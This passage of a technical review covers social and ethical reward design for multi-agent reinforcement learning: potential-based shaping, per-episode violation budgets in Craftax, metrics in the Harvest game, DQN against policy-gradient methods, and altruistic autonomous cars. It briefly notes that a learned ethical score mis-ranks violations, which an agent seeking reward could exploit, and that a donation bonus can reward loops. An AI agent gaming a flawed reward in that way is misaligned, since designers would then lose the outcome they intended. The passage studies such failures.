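$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 0.7 for each apple in the box, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the box starts with five apples. Giving an apple earns $0.99 \times 4.2 - 3.5 = 0.658$. Taking it back earns $0.99 \times 3.5 - 4.2 = -0.735$. With the second amount discounted by one step, the two actions together earn −0.070, exactly what the agent would have earned by standing still for two steps.

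Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, every policy's return changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and their ranking stays the same.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended this result to Markov games in which each agent may have its own potential. They showed that shaping lowers agent $i$'s equilibrium value for every joint action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi_i(s)$. An agent that could not gain by changing its policy before shaping still cannot, so the shaped and original games have the same Nash equilibria. Conversely, they proved that a shaping term without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

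This guarantee is also a limitation for a designer who wants cooperation. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both actions start from the same state and end the game. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to both, and defecting still earns 1 more. Only a term that changes the equilibria, such as a share of the partner's payoff, can make cooperation the better choice.

Shaping can still help when cooperation is already one of several equilibria, as it can be in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Garrido-Merchán notes that shaping preserves the set of equilibria but can affect which one the agents reach. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) reports preliminary experiments in which reinforcement learners with a shaped reward could lead an adaptive opponent to stable cooperation and also learn a best response to a fixed opponent.

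The guarantee requires the shaping term and the learner to use the same $\gamma$. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments, and reports that the mismatch had a negligible practical effect. In an episode that never ends, though, the mismatch rewards the agent, apart from a constant, with an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ for each state it reaches, which is 5% of the potential when the learner's $\gamma$ is 0.95.

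That small reward is a real social term, and it doesn't encourage loops, because an agent earns more by leaving an apple in the box than by repeatedly taking it out and putting it back. The fairness reward in DECAF, based on the change in each agent's distance from average wealth, has the same form. It can therefore change the agents' behaviour without rewarding them for creating inequality and then removing it. But rewarding a state instead of an act still fails if the designer picks the wrong state, since a donation box can stay full while a neighbour starves.

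### A good average can hide bad episodes

Suppose one agent harms one creature in each of ten episodes, while another harms ten creatures in one episode and none in the other nine. Both harm an average of one creature per episode, so a reward or test based on that average will not distinguish them, even if the designer cares about the worst episodes.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this with single PPO agents in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, killing a harmless creature counted as a violation, although growing plants offered another source of food. An agent with no ethical reward killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes. They compared four methods:

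- a fixed penalty for each violation, in some versions ending the episode after one or more;
- a weighted sum of game reward and penalties;
- a penalty that training adjusts automatically to keep the *average* number of violations within a budget;
- a score that applies a budget to *each episode*.

For an episode with game return $R$, $v$ violations and a budget of $k$, the fourth method's score is

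$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. With a budget of one violation and a return of 34, the score is 34 for an episode with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A second violation loses the agent nearly everything it has earned in the episode, and good behaviour in other episodes can't make up for it.

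At each step, the agent's reward is the change in this score, and its input includes the agent's own running totals. The rewards add up to exactly the episode's final score only if they are not discounted. Singh and colleagues trained with $\gamma$ at 0.99 and estimated that discounting could shift returns by as much as 3 to 4 points. This reward resembles shaping, but it changes which policy is best because the score does not return to 0 at the end of the episode.

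All four methods lay on the same curve in a plot of average return and average violation rate. The table compares three of them at similar returns, using about 2,400 test episodes for each.

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget for the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
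| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Part of the weighted sum's poor result comes from its place on the curve, because that agent committed almost twice as many violations per step as the other two. The two budget methods are a fairer comparison because they had almost the same return and violation rate. Between them, budgeting each episode gave a real but small gain.

The difference between the agents was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. At matched returns, the agent with a budget for each episode exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the agent with a budget for the average. But one training run in that task collapsed, and the agents had little reason to use their allowance. The weighted-sum agent did not control bad episodes as well even when given the same running totals as input, so the extra information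 alone doesn't explain the result.

Singh and colleagues also tried learning the score from ranked examples instead of writing it by hand. In a third task, no example episode contained more than one violation, and the learned score was wrong outside that range. For an episode with a return of 40, it rated three violations (−21.9) above one (−26.2). An agent seeking reward might find this error.

All of this concerns single PPO agents, but the method turns the score into one number per step, so a DQN could learn from it too. With several agents, the designer would also have to decide whether each agent has its own budget or the group shares one. One agent could use up a shared budget.

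### Raising one social metric can lower another

A group has more than one outcome worth caring about, and a reward based on one of them leaves the others unprotected. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, examined this in a version of the Harvest game with five independent PPO agents. The agents could tag one another, which removed the target from play for a while. Four metrics described each episode:

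- **Efficiency:** the group's total reward per step.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability:** the average time at which agents collected apples.
- **Peace:** the share of time that agents spent in play instead of removed by a tag.

Equality, sustainability and peace scores can all be high in a bad episode. If all five agents eat 10 apples, equality is 1. If four eat 100 and the fifth eats 50, equality falls to 0.91, although even the worst-off agent has five times as much. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that eat at a steady rate score about 500 for sustainability, while agents that eat nothing until the final steps score nearly 1,000. A group that strips the orchard without tagging anyone gets the maximum peace score.

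Caftory and colleagues did not write a formula for each agent's reward. Their program ranked pairs of whole episodes by a chosen metric and trained a network to predict rewards for individual steps that would reproduce the ranking. If the predicted rewards in two episodes add up to $x$ and $y$, the network's probability that the first is better is

$$\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{y}}$$

The agents then learned only from the predicted rewards. One version trained the network on all the agents' combined experience in an episode. The other trained it on each agent's experience separately but gave every agent the whole episode's ranking, so an agent that behaved badly in a highly ranked episode still counted as a good example.

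Agents trained directly to collect apples over-harvested and never recovered, while agents trained with either version of the new method sustained their harvests. But when efficiency was the only target, equality fell steadily under the version that treated agents separately. Caftory and colleagues then ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality. The groups at first over-harvested more than before, but both versions ended with high equality. Adding peace or sustainability to the target in the same way also improved that metric without reducing efficiency.

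The results come from five runs per condition in one game. The agents were also alike, which makes equality easier to reconcile with efficiency than if some gathered much faster than others. Multiplying the total by equality still allows trade-offs, since a total of 500 with an equality of 0.8 scores the same as a total of 400 shared equally.

The two versions' reward networks also learned different things. The network trained on whole groups predicted less reward for eating an isolated apple than a clustered one, which matches how the orchard regrows. The other network's predictions did not differ significantly between isolated and clustered apples, even though its agents also harvested sustainably. Agents can therefore score similarly in training with quite different learned rewards, and they might behave differently in a new orchard.

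### How to test for the good itself

The first requirement is an outcome measure that the agents were not trained on. In the donation example, counting the apples that reach people who need them reveals the loop that the bonus hides. Singh and colleagues tested all their agents in a copy of the game that recorded every violation without penalising it or ending the episode. They also replaced the game's achievement record, which counts only the first killing of each type of creature and would have made the most harmful agents look better.

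Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams seldom shared test settings and generally compared ethical agents with baselines that had no ethical component. Beating such a baseline provides little evidence about whether one ethical reward is better than another.

A total across agents can hide how the agent who most needs help is doing. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) used the ethical gathering game with four efficient agents and one inefficient one. A multi-agent PPO method that gave ethics strict priority produced a reference policy. Independent PPO agents then learned from a weighted sum of rewards.

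| Measure | Reference policy | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which all five survived | 99% | 98% |
| Total ethical return | 29.05 | 29.25 |
| Total task return | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Weakest agent's task return | −7.9 | −18.1 |

The two groups look equally good by survival and ethical return. But the weakest agent did much worse in the second group, where it lost more points for being short of apples. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the others. Some donations may therefore have returned apples that the weakest agent could otherwise have gathered itself, and the donors earned a bonus for each donation. Survival still depended on the ethical reward, since all five agents survived in only 66% of episodes without it.

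A group also has to interact with agents it did not train with. Ghasemi and Crowley propose changing an agent's partners and incentives after training to see whether its ethical behaviour lasts, though they ran no experiments. Findings described earlier suggest that it often will not. Guilt-prone agents did well only when they made up much of the group, and PPO agents trained to chase a target together did much worse with an unfamiliar partner.

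Three tests would cover most of these cases. The simplest pairs agents from different training runs. Ten runs of a two-player game give 90 new pairings without further training, and poor results would show that partners had learned habits that work only with each other. A second test adds agents trained on the task reward alone. The hardest test freezes the group's policies and trains a new selfish agent, such as a DQN, to exploit them for as much reward as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a patient new agent that can see the last moves should learn to exploit agents that maximise the sum of payoffs, but to cooperate with tit-for-tat players. Finding no exploit is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough, so the designer should repeat the search from several starting points.

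Repeated training runs matter because failures can be rare. If a reward leads to a bad outcome in one training run out of ten, three runs will miss it 73% of the time and 20 runs 12% of the time. It takes 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. The 2,400 episodes behind each row of the Craftax table came from three training runs, so they measure those agents precisely but are much weaker evidence of what a fourth run would produce.

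Finally, a designer should test a range of social weights, because a weight chosen for one population may be too small for another. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues repeatedly halved the interval between 0 and 10, training a group at each of six weights. They settled on about 1.7 when four of the five agents were efficient and 2.5 when only two were. Weights of 5 or more reduced task returns for little ethical gain.

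Repeatedly halving the interval of weights saves training runs, but it assumes that every weight above some threshold works and every weight below it fails. One unlucky run can send the search in the wrong direction. The test for each weight also measured only the group's ethical return, so it could not have revealed the worst-off agent's losses. An evenly spaced sweep with several runs per weight requires more training, but it can show where the worst-off agent's task return starts to fall while the ethical score is still rising.

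## When is deep Q-learning a better choice than policy-gradient learning?

Deep Q-learning is the natural choice when agents have few possible actions, when experience is hard to collect, or when a program has to compare what an action is worth to different agents. Policy-gradient learning has the advantage when an agent must set continuous quantities or choose at random with particular probabilities. Few experiments have compared the two under the same social reward. In the closest comparisons, the form of the reward and the network design affected the results at least as much as the learning method.

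### How policy gradients work

A policy-gradient network outputs a probability for each action instead of a value. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities, then compares the return with what it expected. If the return was better, the update makes that action more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $A$ is how much the return exceeded the expected return. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.5, the policy has a single weight (the log-odds of cooperating), and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If cooperating returns 1 point more than expected, the probability rises to about 0.512. In actor-critic methods, a second network called the critic estimates the expected return.

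PPO limits the incentive to make large policy changes on one batch of data. It divides each action's new probability by its old one, and the training objective stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For an action that starts with a probability of 50%, raising it past 60% on that batch therefore doesn't improve the objective any further.

Much of the evidence on social rewards comes from experiments with PPO, including the work on self-interest levels, the ethical gathering game, artificial guilt and per-episode budgets. Five of the six methods in *SocialJax* are forms of PPO. Wong and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers were leaning towards policy-based methods.

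### The case for Q-learning

A DQN can learn from the same experience many times. If it trains on a batch of 32 stored transitions after every step, it uses each transition 32 times on average. In the Clean Up game, *SocialJax* trained PPO, a policy-gradient method, for 300 million steps. PPO collected 256,000 steps at a time and went over them twice before discarding them.

Reusing stored experience helps most when new experience is slow or costly to gather, as with physical robots. It hardly matters in a fast simulator. *SocialJax* can run a billion steps of a simple two-player game within three hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 150 hours or more for older software. This speed may partly explain why PPO is so popular in this field. Stored data also goes out of date as the other agents learn, so a DQN may not be able to use all the experience it keeps. Wong and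 colleagues point out that some actor-critic methods, such as soft actor-critic, also learn from old data.

The stronger argument for deep Q-learning is that Q-values estimate how much an agent would gain from one action over another, which action probabilities don't. Suppose two robots need the same charger. The first expects a return of 10 with the charger and 9 without it, and the second expects 6 and 1. Giving the charger to the second robot produces a total of 15, and giving it to the first produces 11. A controller can work this out from Q-values if both robots' returns are on the same scale. Two well-trained policies would each choose the charger almost every time, so their probabilities would not show which robot needs it more. PPO's critic doesn't provide this information either, because it normally estimates the value of a state rather than of each action. DECAF depends on such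 comparisons. It also keeps task and social values separate, so a designer can see which aim decided a choice.

Ranking actions by Q-value also gives an agent a second choice if the first is unsafe. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) used such a ranking in simulated cars in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*. Before a car acts, their program estimates the time to a collision. If the time is too short, the car takes the action with the highest Q-value among those that pass the test. The program also stores the rejected action in the replay buffer with a penalty, so the network learns from the predicted collision without a crash. A policy-gradient agent could drop unsafe actions too, but PPO could not reuse the rejected ones in this way without further changes.

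### The case for policy gradients

A small error can change a DQN's greedy action, whereas the same error would usually shift a policy-gradient agent's action probabilities only slightly. The policy-gradient agent's partners therefore have more stable behavior to adapt to, though PPO, a policy-gradient method, also has unintended policy changes.

Unlike a greedy DQN, policy-gradient agents can also represent mixed strategies, such as the fair equilibrium in the game of Chicken. But they won't necessarily reach such an equilibrium, and whether they do may depend on how much they explore.

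Continuous actions most clearly favour policy-gradient learning. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) considers agents that share energy in a neighbourhood electricity network. If an agent can consume between 0 and 1,000 watt-hours in steps of 1, it has 1,001 possible actions. If it also chooses how much to buy from the same range, it has about a million. A standard DQN would need an output for each action, but a policy network could output four numbers, an average and a spread for each of the two quantities.

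Coarser steps help only for a while. With 11 levels per quantity, two quantities give 121 actions, but six give about 1.8 million.

Chaput and colleagues nevertheless kept Q-learning and changed how it represents actions. Their methods, QSOM and QDSOM, combine a Q-table with *self-organising maps*, and QDSOM uses a dynamic version of these maps. Each map holds a limited number of typical examples and moves them towards the data, so common cases have more examples nearby. This lets a table of manageable size cover continuous situations and actions.

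Both methods outperformed the baseline reinforcement learning algorithms and adapted when the researchers changed the reward function to represent a change in society's ethical views. Continuous actions therefore don't rule out Q-learning. But these methods use tables, so their success is not evidence that a DQN would do equally well on the same problem.

### Results on shared tasks

On purely cooperative tasks, neither deep Q-learning nor policy-gradient learning consistently does better. Independent DQNs earned a little more on average than PPO in the climbing game, and PQN combined with VDN beat multi-agent PPO in fast simulated battles, so Q-learning appears able to compete in large cooperative games.

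*SocialJax* extends the comparison to nine social dilemmas with two to seven agents. VDN, its only value-based method, earned higher returns than PPO with individual rewards in six games: Coins, three versions of Commons Harvest, Mushrooms and a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map. However, the two methods differ in reward as well as algorithm, because VDN learns from the team's total reward while each PPO agent learns from its own. Comparing VDN with PPO trained on a common reward is fairer.

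The suite also counts cooperative acts, which show where VDN had trouble. MAPPO is the version of PPO with a shared critic.

| Game and measure | PPO, own reward | PPO, common reward | MAPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Partnership, apples left growing | 1.42 | 17.75 | 15.56 | 27.34 |
| Mushrooms, blue ones eaten (they feed only others) | 4.07 | 19.55 | 22.96 | 10.02 |
| Clean Up, river tiles cleaned | 9.28 | 109.54 | 133.99 | 13.71 |
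| Gift Refinement, tokens received as gifts | 0.03 | 28.37 | 20.24 | 0.01 |

VDN agents learned to leave apples on the trees, but they cleaned very little and gave almost nothing away. The number of apples left is an imperfect measure, because agents that never harvest also leave plenty. *SocialJax* attributes VDN's weakness in the harder games to its assumption that the team's value is the sum of individual values. This explanation fits Clean Up, where apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so the value of one agent's cleaning depends on whether others clean too.

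This can't be the whole explanation, because independent PPO agents with a common reward have no model of the team's joint value, yet they cleaned eight times as much. Exploration could be another cause. An agent that acts at random only occasionally will seldom clean at the same time as two others, whereas a policy-gradient agent can keep a fairly high probability of cleaning for a long stretch of training.

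The Coins result also needs some caution. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The group's return therefore can't exceed the number of matching coins collected. VDN collected 15 matching coins, so its return was at most 15, yet individual PPO, which VDN supposedly beat, had a return of 39 when tested alongside reward exchange.

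Committing to a team reward can also lower returns. In the *SocialJax* suite, PPO agents earned 1,780 in Clean Up with a social weight of 0.5, compared with 970 under a common reward. In Gift Refinement, they did better under the common reward, earning 505 compared with 299. VDN can't use the intermediate weight because it needs one quantity that every agent maximises. Independent DQNs could, but *SocialJax* doesn't include them, so its results are evidence about VDN more than about deep Q-learning in general.

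### Automated cars that take other drivers into account

A DQN suits driving if the program chooses between manoeuvres and a separate controller handles the steering. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a car that has to join a busy motorway before its ramp ends. The traffic included four automated cars and 20 modelled human-driven ones. Each automated car could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before.

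The reward used *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs other people's outcomes against their own. It takes the form of an angle $\varphi$:

$$R_i = r_i\cos\varphi + \big(R_i^{\text{auto}}\sin\theta + R_i^{\text{human}}\cos\theta\big)\sin\varphi$$

The car's own reward, $r_i$, depends on its speed and distance travelled, with a penalty for abrupt changes in acceleration. $R_i^{\text{auto}}$ and $R_i^{\text{human}}$ are the rewards of nearby automated and human-driven cars, with closer cars counting more. The second angle, $\theta$, sets how much weight each group gets, and 45° weights them equally. Both groups' rewards include a bonus when the merging car gets onto the motorway.

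Dividing the reward by $\cos\varphi$ shows that the angle is equivalent to a social weight of $\tan\varphi$. At 0° the car is selfish. An angle of 18.4° corresponds to a weight of 1/3, the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, and 45° corresponds to a weight of 1. At 90° the car's own reward has no weight.

To limit non-stationarity, one car at a time updated its Q-network while the others kept theirs fixed, and then all the cars copied the updated network. The training program also sampled stored transitions from near the merging point more often, because most of each episode was uneventful cruising.

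Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles, from selfish to altruistic, to find the one with the lowest average of the crash and failed-merge rates. The best angle lay between the two extremes. They show it on a graph but don't state a figure, so a designer can't simply adopt their value.

*SocialJax* appears to contradict this, because returns in all nine of its games were highest at 90°. In Clean Up, PPO agents earned 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. But under its formula, agents keep their full task reward at every angle and receive a penalty when the ratio of others' rewards to their own departs from the target. An "altruistic" agent is therefore still rewarded for collecting apples, while a car at 90° gets no reward for its own progress. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty using agents at 90°, which favoured that setting.

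With the best angle and equal concern for both groups, a human-driven car failed to merge in 12.2% of test episodes. When only one of the four automated cars was altruistic, 74.4% of merges failed. Most merges also failed when the automated cars had concern only for each other. In a typical success, one automated car slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap while the others sped up.

Some human-driven cars had to brake behind the car that made room, but human-driven cars as a group still travelled farther on average than they did among selfish automated cars. The distance travelled is a useful check because the altruistic cars were expected to help with merging, since the merge bonus dominated their reward and selfish cars received no such bonus.

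Valiente and colleagues later compared several learners in the same simulated traffic. Among aggressive human drivers, an actor-critic system from *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) crashed in 14.8% of episodes. A DQN with the same kind of network, which processes a series of traffic snapshots, crashed in about 3%, and the safety check described above reduced that to well under 1%. A DQN with a simpler network crashed in about 31%, so the two DQNs differed more from each other than the better one did from the actor-critic system. The comparison didn't include PPO.

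The cars' behaviour also depended on the drivers they had trained with. Cars trained among cautious drivers did badly among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on other drivers to make room. Training with moderate or mixed drivers worked better.

All these results come from simulations that model human drivers with standard traffic formulas. Real drivers might exploit a car that reliably gives way, much as defectors exploit unconditional cooperators.

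Benefits to human drivers also look smaller when automated cars choose routes through a city instead of manoeuvres on a motorway. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), even automated cars with a "social" reward made human drivers' journeys about 0.7% worse. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt with 40% of cars automated. Selfish routing lengthened other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%. The increase fell to 1.1% when each automated car's reward also accounted for the delay it imposed on others, but the system performed poorly when the researchers gave that delay more weight.
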